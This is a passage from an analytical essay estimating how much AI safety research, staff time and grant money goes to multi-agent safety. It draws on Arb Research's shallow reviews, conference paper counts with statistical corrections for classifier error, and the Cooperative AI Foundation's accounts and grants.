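The first four agendas roughly match the middle definition, but they include some work that doesn't fit it and may leave out some that does. "Aligned to who?" includes *Gradual Disempowerment*, which is about structural risk, and an index of how much power different AI actors have. The social-contract agenda includes *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, a paper on how models generalise that also appears under pretraining and was probably included here by accident. "Aligning to context" arguably belongs in the middle definition too, since one of its papers is about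 what human values are and how to align AI to them. Including that agenda raises the share from 5.3% to 6.3%.

The 8.0% is a poor estimate of the broad share. Arb Research leaves out policy and indirect risk, and therefore most work on structural risk. It also leaves out most game theory and cooperative MARL, because that work has no safety aim. Meanwhile, "Aligning what?" includes drives inside a single AI, which none of the three definitions covers. The figure is better understood as the share of listed work that one team of reviewers considers multi-agent.

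All these figures count listings, and a paper can have more than one. The 62 listings cover at most 59 distinct works, because the patchwork paper, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* and *Promises Made, Promises Kept* each appear under two of the six agendas. Dividing 59 by 772 would not give a fair share, because the rest of the list also has repeats. For example, one paper on hidden signals in training data appears under three agendas.

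### Why small agendas look bigger in outputs than in people

The output lists also overrepresent small agendas, and this bias matters more. Arb Research wanted to help readers find their way around, so it lists only "some outputs" for each agenda, and small agendas get nearly as many as large ones. The extreme case is iterative alignment, the routine work of training models to behave better, which occupies whole teams at most of the AI companies. Arb Research estimates that it has more than 500 FTEs "in some sense", but the table's two entries for it list only 18 outputs. The six multi-agent agendas have 62 outputs and at most 65 FTEs.

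Shares of FTEs avoid this problem, but the estimates are mostly wide ranges. The estimate for control is 5 to 50 FTEs, and the estimate for chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, is 10 to 100. For the 63 agendas with an estimate, the low ends add up to 1,142 FTEs and the high ends to 2,872. Three of these agendas are listed only as "100+", which counts here as 100 at both ends, so the true upper total is higher.

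A simple way to calculate a range for the multi-agent share is to divide the low multi-agent figure by the low total and the high figure by the high total, but this assumes that Arb Research erred in the same direction everywhere. A more cautious way is to pair the low multi-agent figure with the high figure for everything else, and the high multi-agent figure with the low one. For all six agendas together, this gives a lowest share of 40 ÷ (40 + 2,807) = 1.4% and a highest share of 65 ÷ (65 + 1,102) = 5.6%.

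| Agendas | FTEs | Low ÷ low | High ÷ high | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two | 20–25 | 1.8% | 0.9% | 0.7%–2.2% |
| First four | 30–50 | 2.6% | 1.7% | 1.1%–4.3% |
| All six | 40–65 | 3.5% | 2.3% | 1.4%–5.6% |

The high estimates give lower multi-agent shares than the low estimates, because the high end of the range is only 1.6 times the low end for multi-agent work but about 2.5 times for the other agendas. Dividing low by low and high by high therefore gives a much narrower range of shares than the estimates justify.

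In every row, the share of outputs is above the top of the full range for FTEs. Including iterative alignment would widen the gap. Arb Research gives a figure of 500 people for that agenda in its text but not in the table. Adding them to the total lowers the range to 0.6–1.5% for the first two agendas and 1.2–3.9% for all six. They belong in the total if training a chatbot to follow instructions counts as safety research rather than ordinary product development. Counting people on the nine other agendas with no estimate, such as debate and agent foundations, would lower the FTE shares a little further.

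The multi-agent figures are plausibly too low. The report on multi-agent risks by Hammond and colleagues has more than 40 authors, yet Arb Research estimates only 10 FTEs for the agenda that contains it. Most of those authors presumably spend most of their time on other work, but an estimate like this can easily miss contributions of a few weeks each, and the field seems to rely on such contributions.

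Double counting, by contrast, would make the estimates too high. Arb Research names nine people under the tools agenda, and seven of them also appear under the theory agenda. If the team estimated each agenda separately and counted the same person as a full FTE in both, the combined 20 to 25 FTEs is too high. The total could be too high for the same reason, since the table's entries for "pragmatic interpretability" and "other interpretability" begin with the same names and give the same range of 30 to 60 FTEs.

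One correction suggests that the true figures may lie near the low ends of the ranges. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) first listed Alex Altair's agent-foundations group at 1 to 10 FTEs. The compilers changed the entry after Altair commented that the average for the year was 2. If the upper ends of the other wide ranges are also too high, the real total is closer to 1,142 than to 2,872, and the multi-agent share is in the upper half of its range. One group is weak evidence for this, but the compilers could easily test it by asking twenty more groups.

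*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* is only a partial check, because it counts staff by organisation instead of by agenda. According to a 2025 reply to a reader's question in the comments under that analysis, most technical FTEs work on empirical topics such as the alignment of language models, jailbreaks and robustness. This is consistent with the low multi-agent share but does not quantify it.

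### The new heading in 2025

Arb Research added a section called "Multi-agent first" in 2025, so multi-agent work appears to grow from nothing to 62 outputs in a single year. This exaggerates the growth, because much of the work was already in earlier editions under other names. A new heading exaggerates growth in the same way between the two Singapore Consensus documents.

The 2023 edition had four main headings, and cooperation was the last of several topics under "Theory". Other multi-agent work was scattered. The Alignment of Complex Systems group, which said it wanted to shift researchers' attention away from single systems, had a project on what happens when language models interact, including manipulation and conflict. This project would fit even a narrow definition of multi-agent safety, but the edition listed it under evaluations of existing models, with 4 FTEs. The group's work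 on how agents combine into larger agents appeared under agency, with another 4 FTEs.

In the 2024 edition, the compilers moved the project on interacting models to their list of inactive work, the "Graveyard". "Theory" still included the heading "Understand cooperation", which had three entries with FTE estimates. Pluralistic alignment and the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems, each had 10 to 50 FTEs. A group around the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer had 1 to 10.

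These three entries add up to between 21 and 110 FTEs, and the six agendas of 2025 have between 40 and 65. The second range fits inside the first, so the number of people may have tripled, halved or stayed the same. A closer match, which leaves out pluralism, is just as inconclusive, because the Center on Long-Term Risk and Conitzer's group have 11 to 60 FTEs and the first two agendas of 2025 have 20 to 25.

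Counting outputs is a little more informative. The 2024 edition lists two outputs for the Center on Long-Term Risk, four for Conitzer's group, and, under red-teaming, three more papers on collusion or prompt injection between models. Together these are nine of roughly 300 links, or 3%. The equivalent figure for 2025 is the 3.6% above, which includes the four stray papers. Two more papers would bring the 2024 share up to the 2025 figure, so the share may have risen slightly or not at all.

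The number of multi-agent outputs rose, but so did the total number of links, from about 200 in the first edition to 300 in the second and 800 in the third. Arb Research's explanation is "We looked harder and the field has grown", and it estimates the field's growth at around 20% a year. At that rate 300 links would have become 360, so most of the other 440 probably came from looking harder. For the first edition, the compilers made no effort to find academics who don't describe their work as alignment. For the second they searched conferences and arXiv, and for the third they did so systematically. Many people who study games between agents are academics of that kind, so a wider search could raise the multi-agent share even if nobody changed topic.

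Two other changes affect the trend. The 2023 edition put each piece of work in one place, while the 2025 edition allows several, which favours topics that overlap with others. The estimate for iterative alignment also fell, from about 1,000 FTEs in 2023 and over 1,000 in 2024 to over 500 in 2025. It seems unlikely that half of those people left. With the low 2025 estimates for every other agenda, the six multi-agent agendas together would have 1.9% of FTEs if iterative alignment had 1,000, and 2.4% if it had 500. Lowering the iterative alignment estimate could therefore look like growth in multi-agent safety.

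There are also signs that researchers have moved, partly away from multi-agent work. The 2024 edition names five people at the Center on Long-Term Risk, but only one of them, Caspar Oesterheld, is listed under the multi-agent agendas in 2025. The center now appears under the training of models' characters. Mia Taylor, another of the five, appears under emergent misalignment, where training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. The Alignment of Complex Systems group, however, is again listed under the theory agenda. The lists are incomplete, but following people from one edition to the next is a better test of growth than comparing headings.

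### Two hours per entry

The review is shallow, as its title indicates. The compilers allotted two hours to each of 74 agendas, or about 150 hours for the whole technical field, and only about an hour per agenda in the 2024 edition. They say that they are specialists in almost none of the topics and that they use only public information. They can't tell how many people at a company work on interacting agents unless the company publishes something or an employee tells them.

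The search terms are a particular problem for multi-agent safety. The team would include a paper on price-fixing between agents that never uses the phrase "AI safety" only if one of the 120 tracked researchers wrote it, or if it turned up on a forum, in a newsletter or at one of the conferences and workshops the team checked. Arb Research warns that a missing paper or person is not strong evidence that the work is irrelevant.

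The list also contains factual errors. After publication, a commenter pointed out that all three titles in the entry on AE Studio, a company that looks for neglected approaches to alignment, were invented, though the links led to real work with different names. The critique listed in the same entry did not exist, and its web address looked like a placeholder written by a language model. Arb Research says in its description of its methods that it gave language models only one simple task at a time and watched the results closely, but it evidently missed these errors.

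The commenter didn't know how many other entries had the same problem, but at least one other appears to. A paper on inoculation prompting, a training method that uses mild misbehaviour to prevent worse misbehaviour, is listed under two agendas with the same title but different lead authors, Nevan Wichers in one and Said Boulite in the other.

An invented title can lead a coder who sorts papers by title to put a real paper in the wrong category. It does little harm to a count of outputs as long as the link is real, and three entries out of 772 would barely change a share anyway. The team has published its data and links, so a coder could open each paper and apply the codebook to the abstract. At two minutes each, that would take about 26 hours for the 2025 edition and another 17 for the two earlier ones.

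## Estimating the error in a count

The conference count put the multi-agent share at 1.9%, or 45 of 2,328 safety papers. A language model sorted the papers in two steps, and it must have made some mistakes. It may have labelled papers as multi-agent when they weren't, or missed real multi-agent papers at either step. Because the count is only 45, a net error of 20 papers in either direction would change the share by almost half.

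### Sensitivity and specificity

Sensitivity is the proportion of true multi-agent papers that the classifier labels as multi-agent. Specificity is the proportion of all other papers that it correctly leaves out. The observed share mixes correct labels with false alarms:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which dates from 1978 and came from medical testing. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language models that grade answers, and it works the same way for models that sort papers:

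true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The conference project's write-up gives neither rate, so the table applies invented but plausible ones to the 45 papers.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected share | Expected false alarms among the 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 99.5% | 2.1% | 11 |
| 90% | 99.5% | 1.6% | 11 |
| 70% | 99% | 1.4% | 23 |
| 70% | 98% | below zero | more than 45 |

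A half-point change in specificity affects this count more than a twenty-point change in sensitivity, because specificity applies to almost 2,300 papers and sensitivity to about 50. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest, which estimates how often users see content that breaks its rules. If one view in a thousand is a violation, a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand makes about half of all detections wrong. The paper's rule of thumb is to apply the correction once the false-alarm rate reaches a tenth of the observed share, which for the conference count means any specificity below about 99.8%.

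Few classifiers are that good. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of review comments were similar. It got 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs right. The result for dissimilar pairs is a specificity of 96.8%, so the study sets the corrected share to zero whenever the observed share is below 3.2%. If a paper classifier had the same specificity, false positives alone could account for the 45 multi-agent papers.

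The correction is also unreliable when it is based on few hand labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated specificity on one dataset from only three labels, and three of the four corrected shares came out negative. Even if a model identifies all 20 multi-agent papers in a test, its true sensitivity could be as low as 86%. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) therefore includes this uncertainty in the final range instead of treating sensitivity as 100%.

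Lee and colleagues give a formula for doing this. With n papers in the count, m₁ hand-labelled multi-agent papers and m₀ hand-labelled others, and with t for the corrected share, p for the observed one, and Se and Sp for sensitivity and specificity, the variance of t is roughly

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + t² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)²

Suppose someone hand-labels 50 multi-agent papers and 400 others, and the model classifies 35 of the 50 and 398 of the 400 correctly, which are the rates in the top row of the table. With Lee and colleagues' small-sample adjustments, the 95% range for the share is 0.4% to 3.4%. Nearly two thirds of the variance comes from the specificity term, even though the model made only two mistakes on the 400 papers.

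### Papers lost at the first filter

The correction above covers only the 2,328 papers that the model had already accepted as AI safety. It had put 53,466 others into different classes. If just 0.1% of those were really multi-agent safety papers, 53 would be missing from both the numerator and the denominator, and the share would be

(45 + 53) ÷ (2,328 + 53) = 4.1%

So a filter that is right about 999 discarded papers in every 1,000 could still hide more than half of the topic.

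Nobody has measured this loss for the conference project. Silva and Oduro tested their first filter by running a second model on 400 papers and having one author settle the disagreements. None of the disagreements involved a paper that the filter had dropped and the author would have kept. This is mildly reassuring, but the test included only 200 of the 60,916 papers that the filter discarded, and it could easily have missed a loss of one in a thousand. Ruling out a loss of that size by random sampling would require reading about 3,000 discarded abstracts and finding no multi-agent work, which would take about 100 hours at two minutes each.

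### Ranges for a count that includes everything

A different kind of range treats the papers as a sample. The Wilson interval is a standard choice for small shares because it behaves well near zero. For an observed share p among n papers, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 45 of 2,328 this gives 1.45% to 2.58%.

The 2024 study of company papers found no multi-agent papers among 80. When the count is zero, only an upper limit is of interest, meaning the highest true rate at which finding none would not be surprising. For a sample of n papers, the 95% upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 3.7% for 80 papers. Dividing 3 by n gives nearly the same answer and is easier to remember.

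Both intervals need explaining, because neither study drew a sample. The conference project classified every accepted paper, so the share its model labelled as multi-agent safety, 45 of 2,328, has no sampling error. An interval makes sense if we see the papers as one outcome of a process that could have gone differently, with other reviewers or a few other submissions. People take this view when they compare two years or ask what companies tend to publish. Even then, the interval is probably too narrow, because it assumes that papers are independent of each other, and one research group may produce five.

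Neither calculation allows for wrong labels. Silva and Oduro, who also give Wilson intervals for a full set of papers, say theirs have the same limitation. Their interval for 19 multi-agent papers out of 2,182 is 0.56% to 1.36%, which does not overlap the conference project's. Chance alone is therefore a poor explanation for the gap between the two counts. Different labels and the conference project's two extra years (2019 and 2026) are better explanations.

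Rogan-Gladen can't correct a count of zero either. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of a model that missed most of the faults it was meant to detect, points out that no reweighting can recover the true rate from a classifier that never flags anything. The upper bound can still be adjusted. If the company study's labels had a sensitivity of 70%, the true share could be as high as 3.7% ÷ 0.7, or about 5.3%. IAPS reviewed its model's categories by hand, so the sensitivity may well have been higher.

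### Whether two coders agree

Estimating an error rate assumes that each paper has a correct label. The usual way to test that assumption is double coding, in which two people apply the same codebook to the same papers without seeing each other's labels.

Simple agreement is a poor measure for a rare topic. Suppose two coders each read 1,000 safety papers and each mark 20 as multi-agent, but only 10 papers are on both lists. They agree on 980 papers, or 98%. Yet two coders who marked 20 papers each at random would agree on about 96%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

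kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa here is (0.98 − 0.9608) ÷ 0.0392, or 0.49. On the usual scale, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate agreement and anything above 0.80 is almost perfect. Both coders would report a share of 2% despite agreeing only moderately, so matching totals are no evidence that they mean the same thing by multi-agent safety.

Kappa drops sharply when one label dominates, which is a known drawback. Silva and Oduro's two models agreed 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was central enough to a paper, but kappa was only 0.46. Silva and Oduro also report a score of 0.79 on Gwet's AC1, an alternative that estimates chance agreement differently. AC1 runs too high for a topic as rare as multi-agent safety. The two coders above would score 0.98 on it, even though only 10 of the 20 papers on each list appear on both. It is better to report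 kappa alongside this plain overlap.

Published kappas also need checking. Roytburg and Miller report a kappa of 0.925 for two people who checked 120 decisions by their language model. They list 111 examples next to that figure, and 111 ÷ 120 is exactly 0.925, so it appears to be simple agreement mislabeled as kappa. If the decisions were split evenly between yes and no, the real kappa would be about 0.85, which is still very good.

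### Checking by hand

A stratified sample is better than a simple random sample for checking a rare label. It is drawn by dividing the papers into groups and sampling some groups much more heavily than others. A simple random sample of 100 safety papers would include only about two multi-agent papers.

Someone should read all 45 labelled papers to count the false alarms instead of estimating them. Suppose 36 are about multi-agent problems. The reader then draws 400 of the other 2,283 safety papers at random and finds 2 multi-agent papers that the model filed under another topic. That suggests about 11 missed papers among the 2,283, and the Wilson interval for 2 of 400 gives a range of 3 to 41. The share becomes (36 + 11) ÷ 2,328, or 2.0%, with a range of 1.7% to 3.3%. Almost all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the estimate of missed papers.

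Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare Rogan-Gladen with a related method, prediction-powered inference, which subtracts the average error found in a random hand-labelled sample from the model's observed share. They prove that it gives less variable estimates than Rogan-Gladen in large samples. Lee and colleagues reply that such methods can become biased when the hand-labelled papers don't resemble the rest, whereas Rogan-Gladen still works as long as the two error rates stay the same. For a paper count, the choice depends on how the hand-labelled papers were selected. If they were drawn at random, or at random within known groups and then reweighted, subtracting the error is better. If they are just famous multi-agent papers that were easy to collect, only Rogan-Gladen is available, and famous papers are probably easier to recognise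 than obscure ones, so the sensitivity will look too high.

It is harder to estimate how many multi-agent safety papers are among the 53,466 discarded. Dobi and colleagues, who also look for rare items in a large set, give each item a risk score and draw high-scoring items more often, while leaving every item some chance of selection. They weight each item by the inverse of that chance, so the score affects the precision of the estimate but doesn't bias it. A coder could do the same by scoring papers with a long list of multi-agent terms. But suppose the terms pick out 1,500 papers, and the coder also reads 300 of the remaining 51,966 and finds no multi-agent safety papers among them. That result is still statistically compatible with a rate of 1%, or about 520 missed papers. In practice, the coder has to assume that multi-agent safety papers almost always contain at least one term on the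 list, or find other evidence.

### Capture-recapture

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, letting them go and seeing how many of a second catch carry marks. Two independently compiled lists of papers can serve as the two catches:

estimated total = papers on list A × papers on list B ÷ papers on both

Suppose a second search of the same three conferences finds 40 multi-agent papers, 24 of which are among the 45. The estimated total is 45 × 40 ÷ 24 = 75. The two lists together contain 61 papers, so both searches missed about 14. The share would be 3.2%, and would be nearly the same whether the missing papers had been classed as safety papers on another topic or not classed as safety papers at all. The estimate is rough because the lists are short, and a 95% range for the total would be about 62 to 87 even if every assumption held.

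The estimate's weak point is its assumptions that both lists cover the same conferences and years, and that a paper's presence on one doesn't make it more likely to be on the other. If both searches favour papers with "multi-agent" in the title, the lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. Silva and Oduro's 19 papers would make a poor second list because a similar model picked them from the same abstracts, using almost the same topics. The database in *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* is a better candidate, since its compiler found papers by following citations. It isn't fully independent, because Claude still had to recognise each paper as safety research.

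Both lists must also use the same definition, so someone has to apply one codebook to both before comparing them. Silva and Oduro matched their labels with Roytburg and Miller's and found that their first filter had put only 27% of the other study's safety papers in the safety class. It had put 31% in reliability and 32% in general machine learning. Roytburg and Miller define safety more broadly, so very few of these papers were real misses. A calculation that ignored this difference would divide the filter's 3,172 safety papers by 0.27 and give a total of nearly 12,000, most of them apparently missed.

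### How well language models classify abstracts

Medical researchers have tested this most thoroughly, because a systematic review involves finding a few relevant studies among thousands. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* tried six models on 23 reviews. On a balanced test set, up to 93% of the abstracts that a model selected were relevant. On the full search results of 119,695 records, the best combinations of model and prompt still found 76% to 100% of the relevant studies, but at most 10% of what they selected was relevant. This share fell because relevant studies were much rarer in the full results, so false positives far outnumbered them.

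Results also vary with the model and the wording of the prompt. In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials*, which covered five reviews, Llama 3.1 found 90% to 100% of the eligible studies from titles and abstracts, and Qwen 2.5 found 77% to 89%. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* tested 515 prompts on open models. Sensitivity averaged 84% and specificity 37%, with standard deviations of 17 and 24 points.

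These models are old, and medical screeners often accept many false alarms to avoid missing a study, so we can infer little about the conference project from the low specificities. The sensitivities are more useful and suggest that 70% is a little pessimistic for a yes-or-no question, though the project's model had the harder task of picking one topic out of 17.

The tests on AI safety papers gave encouraging results but didn't cover the multi-agent label. Roytburg and Miller's keyword search found 91% of 75 known safety papers but also accepted 41% of 75 unrelated ones, so they added a language model. The 91% is probably too high, because the known papers came from the same surveys that supplied the keywords. One human checker then agreed with the language model on 109 of 120 decisions, and the other on 113.

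Silva and Oduro's two models agreed on whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics 98% of the time, with a kappa of 0.89. Kappa for a paper's topic was 0.83, but that score compared only broad groups of topics. Multi-agent safety shares a group with scalable oversight, which has six times as many papers, so the models could have disagreed about every multi-agent paper without lowering the score, as long as one chose multi-agent safety and the other chose scalable oversight. The sample was also too small to measure agreement on multi-agent papers. It included 100 random safety papers, and at the study's own rate fewer than one of those would be about multi-agent safety.

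An unclear codebook limits how accurately a model can classify papers, and some apparent errors are differences of definition. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised only 80% of the papers that an earlier classifier had labelled as AI-related. But Gemini was instructed to count only papers that used AI as a method, while the earlier classifier also counted papers about AI.

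### The order of the checks

The checks depend on one another, so the order matters:

1. Two people code the same 60 or so abstracts, about half of them likely candidates. If kappa is low, they rewrite the unclear rules and try again with new abstracts, because accuracy means nothing until they agree on the answers.
2. They read every paper that the model labelled as multi-agent safety and remove the false alarms.
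3. They read a random sample of the other safety papers, perhaps 400, which takes about 13 hours.
4. They search the discarded papers with a long list of terms and read the results, adding each find to both the numerator and the denominator.
5. They compile a second list by another route, such as citations, apply the same codebook to it, and use the overlap to estimate how many papers are still missing.
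6. They calculate the range from the uncertainty left by steps 3 to 5, and add a Wilson interval only if they want to generalise beyond the papers they counted.

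## Adding up the grants for multi-agent safety

Grants are hard to add up because the same money turns up in several records, often with a different amount or year in each. The best-documented funder of multi-agent work is the Cooperative AI Foundation, a British charity that publishes audited accounts and a list of its grants. By the narrow definition, it awarded less than $1 million in each year from 2021 to 2024. In 2026, the foundation and other funders announced programmes worth more than $70 million, though only part of that is for multi-agent safety and very little of it can yet be traced to particular projects.

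### What the foundation spent

The figures below come from the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* for the years ended 31 December 2023 and 31 December 2024.

| Period | Grants | Staff, events and other direct costs | Support costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2022 | £12,750 | £50,659 | £28,100 | £91,509 |
| 2023 | £1,811,577 | £354,771 | £178,909 | £2,345,257 |
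| 2024 | £1,028,238 | £683,843 | £19,806 | £1,731,887 |

The first row covers only six months. It is easy to mistake for a full year because the Charity Commission's official register summary, *Financial history*, shows the £91,509 under 31 December 2022 next to two full years. That mistake would overstate the growth in 2023.

The register also lists grants to institutions, which totalled £750,100 in 2024. That figure excludes £278,142 for PhD fellowships, which the accounts class as grants to individuals. A count that used it would miss more than a quarter of the year's grants.

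The register's figures stop at 2024, but a company-data page, *Cooperative AI Foundation*, lists the 2025 accounts as filed. Those accounts should replace the 2025 estimate in the yearly table below.

### Planned, awarded, charged and paid

There are at least four defensible figures for how much the Cooperative AI Foundation gave in 2024. At the end of 2023, it expected to commit up to £1.57 million to new research. According to its *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025* (2024), it then funded three proposals worth about £660,000, less than half of the budget, and asked for revisions to two more worth about £170,000. The trustees' report gives the total for the three as £657,000. The accounts show total grants of £1.03 million, which includes the fellowships and some smaller items.

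The planned figure is the worst of these because it describes what the foundation intended to spend, and the foundation didn't find enough proposals it wanted to fund. The same caution applies to any funding call that offers "up to" an amount.

The foundation records a grant as spending in the year it makes the offer or, if the offer has conditions, the year the recipient meets them. The university may get the money much later. During 2023, the foundation's accrued costs and deferred income rose from £5,400 to £1.53 million. If nearly all of that was grants promised but not yet paid, only about £0.3 million of the year's £1.81 million had reached researchers by December.

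For a funding share, it is usually best to count each grant in the year it was awarded, because other funders' databases tend to record awards. For comparison with papers, it is better to spread each grant over the years when the researchers do the work. Either method is fine as long as the numerator and denominator use the same method.

### Matching the list to the accounts

The Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) published a list of 12 research grants in December 2024, and the Cooperative AI Foundation (2025) added five more the following July. The grants are listed in four currencies. Stanford University's grant is $500,000 on the list and £392,695 in the foundation's 2023 accounts, so the foundation used a rate of $1.273 to the pound. A single rate of $1.27 for all years is good enough here, and it stops currency movements from looking like changes in funding. Two Swedish grants are small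 enough that a rate of ten kronor to the dollar is accurate enough.

Converting the grants also exposes mistakes. At the 2023 exchange rate, Harvard's two grants match the accounts almost to the pound, and so do the two halves of a grant shared by the University of Washington and Berkeley. The list gives $123,682 for Cornell's grant, but the accounts give £194,277, almost exactly twice as much after conversion. Either the foundation entered the grant twice in its accounts or the list shows only half of it. The difference is about $124,000, more than some of the other grants are worth.

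The list and the accounts can also disagree on dates. The list dates a $500,000 grant to Carnegie Mellon University from 2021 to 2025, but about $392,000 of it appears in the 2023 accounts. The list also dates a £166,370 grant to the University of Oxford from 2021 to 2023, but the accounts from July 2022 onwards don't include it. The foundation may have charged it earlier, or somebody else may have paid it. The safest rule is to use the accounts for the year and the list for the purpose, and to give a range where they conflict.

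### Coding seventeen grants

The table applies the codebook to the 17 grants, using the foundation's own summaries. Each grant appears once, under the strictest definition it meets.

| Code | Grants | Amount | Share of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 4 | $0.64 million | 17% |
| Middle | 1 | $0.23 million | 6% |
| Broad | 9 | $1.80 million | 49% |
| Doubtful or outside | 3 | $1.01 million | 27% |

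Even at a charity devoted to cooperative AI, only about a sixth of the listed money goes to grants whose stated aim is narrow multi-agent safety. More than three quarters of that sixth is the Carnegie Mellon grant, which supports a laboratory for the game theory of advanced agents. It counts as narrow because one sentence in its summary is about avoiding catastrophic cooperation failure between AI systems. Without that sentence, it would count as broad, and the narrow share would fall to 4%.

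The other three narrow grants are small. One funded research on how an agent can steer its opponents' learning away from outcomes that are bad for everyone. Another, to the Center on Long-Term Risk, supports research on how AI agents might acquire goals such as spite towards other agents. The third paid the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute to study what interactions between AI agents could mean for international security.

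Most of the broad grants fund research on how agents learn to cooperate, with no harm named in their summaries. The University of Washington's $293,574 project is a borderline case. It studies how cooperative norms emerge among self-interested agents that share a limited resource. A coder who treats exhausting the resource as the harm would classify the grant as narrow, which would raise the narrow share from 17% to 25%.

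*Policy Aggregation*, a $233,264 grant to Harvard, is hard to place for a different reason. It aims to align one AI system with a whole group, by combining the members' preferences through voting or by maximising the product of their benefits. The project therefore has several principals and is also mechanism design. The question about several principals comes first in the codebook, so the grant is classed as middle. If the question about mechanism design came first, the grant would be classed as broad.

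The Stanford grant is even harder to classify. It pays for experiments in which people watch simulated agents help or hinder one another and then judge what happened. The researchers want to model how people make these judgements, which depend on what an agent caused and what it seems to have intended. The summary describes no harm, and the project doesn't combine anyone's preferences and is closer to psychology than to game theory. It would meet the broad definition only if the coder stretched "cooperative MARL" to include any study of agents cooperating in a simulation. The grant is for $500,000, the same as the Carnegie Mellon grant, and including it would raise the broad total from $2.68 million to $3.18 million.

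The other two doubtful grants have the same problem in a milder form, since the harms they study don't need a second AI system. The $450,000 grant shared by Washington and Berkeley funds tests of how language models negotiate and deceive, but in conversation with people. The grant to Uppsala University funds work on measuring how well AI systems can coerce, mainly out of concern about misuse.

These codes are based on the funder's summary of each grant, which is about a paragraph long. The full proposals might name harms that the summaries leave out, in which case the narrow share is too low. The foundation's mission includes avoiding the worst cooperation failures involving AI, so one could also argue that this is the stated aim of every grant it makes. Nearly all the money would then count as narrow, but the funder's name would be deciding the code, which the codebook is meant to prevent.

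### Spreading the grants over time

Here are the same 17 grants, each divided equally among the calendar years on the list, in thousands of dollars. Each column includes the one before it, and the last adds the three doubtful grants.

| Year | Narrow | Middle | Broad | All 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 100 | 100 | 170 | 170 |
| 2022 | 100 | 100 | 170 | 170 |
| 2023 | 113 | 113 | 355 | 505 |
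| 2024 | 100 | 217 | 871 | 1,271 |
| 2025 | 185 | 301 | 748 | 1,180 |
| 2026 | 47 | 47 | 314 | 346 |

A further $53,000 falls in 2027. In the accounts, grants peak in 2023 at about $2.3 million. When they are spread over the years of work, as in this table, they peak in 2024 at a little over half that amount. Funding in 2024 therefore fell sharply according to the accounts but more than doubled according to the table.

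The apparent fall in 2026 occurs only because the list had no grants starting that year. Four grants from 2025 were also still unpublished in July 2025. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Blog* shows a newer list dated April 2026, and a full count should start from that.

The fellowships are missing from the table as well. In autumn 2024 the Cooperative AI Foundation offered full funding to eight doctoral students, and the 2024 charge of £278,142 works out to about $44,000 each. The foundation's *Apply to the Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship by November 16th* (2025) offers the best candidates up to $40,000 a year plus budgets for travel and computing, so the 2024 charge looks like one year of support, with the rest to appear in later accounts. Some of the newer fellows are doing narrow work. According to *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026), one plans to study how agents coordinate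 covertly, and another will build decoy agents that test whether other agents will collude.

### Money counted twice

The Cooperative AI Foundation's own money comes mainly from one donor. Its 2023 accounts describe a four-year commitment of £8.95 million from Polaris Ventures, and its 2024 accounts describe one of $11.4 million from Macroscopic Ventures. The two sums are equal at the 2023 exchange rate, so they are almost certainly one commitment recorded under the donor's old and new names. The foundation's home page lists $15 million from Macroscopic Ventures, which may include earlier funding. Adding all three figures would give nearly $38 million and almost certainly count some of the money more than once.

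Even the correct pledge shouldn't be added to the foundation's grants, because the same money could be counted more than once. Suppose the donor gives the foundation $100,000, the foundation passes it to a training programme, and the programme pays a researcher. Three organisations can each report $100,000 of funding, but only $100,000 of research gets done. The foundation does make grants like this, such as the £54,544 it gave in 2024 to MATS, a fellowship programme for safety researchers that also has its own donors and budget.

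The way to avoid this is to follow the money to the last organisation whose records give an amount, and count it there:

funding = grants to outside recipients + funders' own research − grants that recipients pass on and the count includes again

Anyone who adds the Center on Long-Term Risk's whole research budget to the numerator has to subtract the £74,344 the centre received from the foundation, because that money pays for part of the same budget.

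Tracing a grant to the research it funded can also change how the grant is coded. *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* (Tilli and Eddington, 2025) describes the work of two scholars supported through the partnership with MATS. One developed a way to measure how much power a language-model agent has, prompted by the risk that such agents will seek power. This is useful safety research, and a cooperative AI charity helped fund it, but it doesn't meet the narrow definition because a single agent can seek power.

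### Staff, events and overheads

Grants made up 77% of the foundation's spending in 2023 and 59% in 2024. Staff costs more than doubled to £381,545, and spending on events rose to £249,931. Total spending fell by 26%, while grants fell by 43%.

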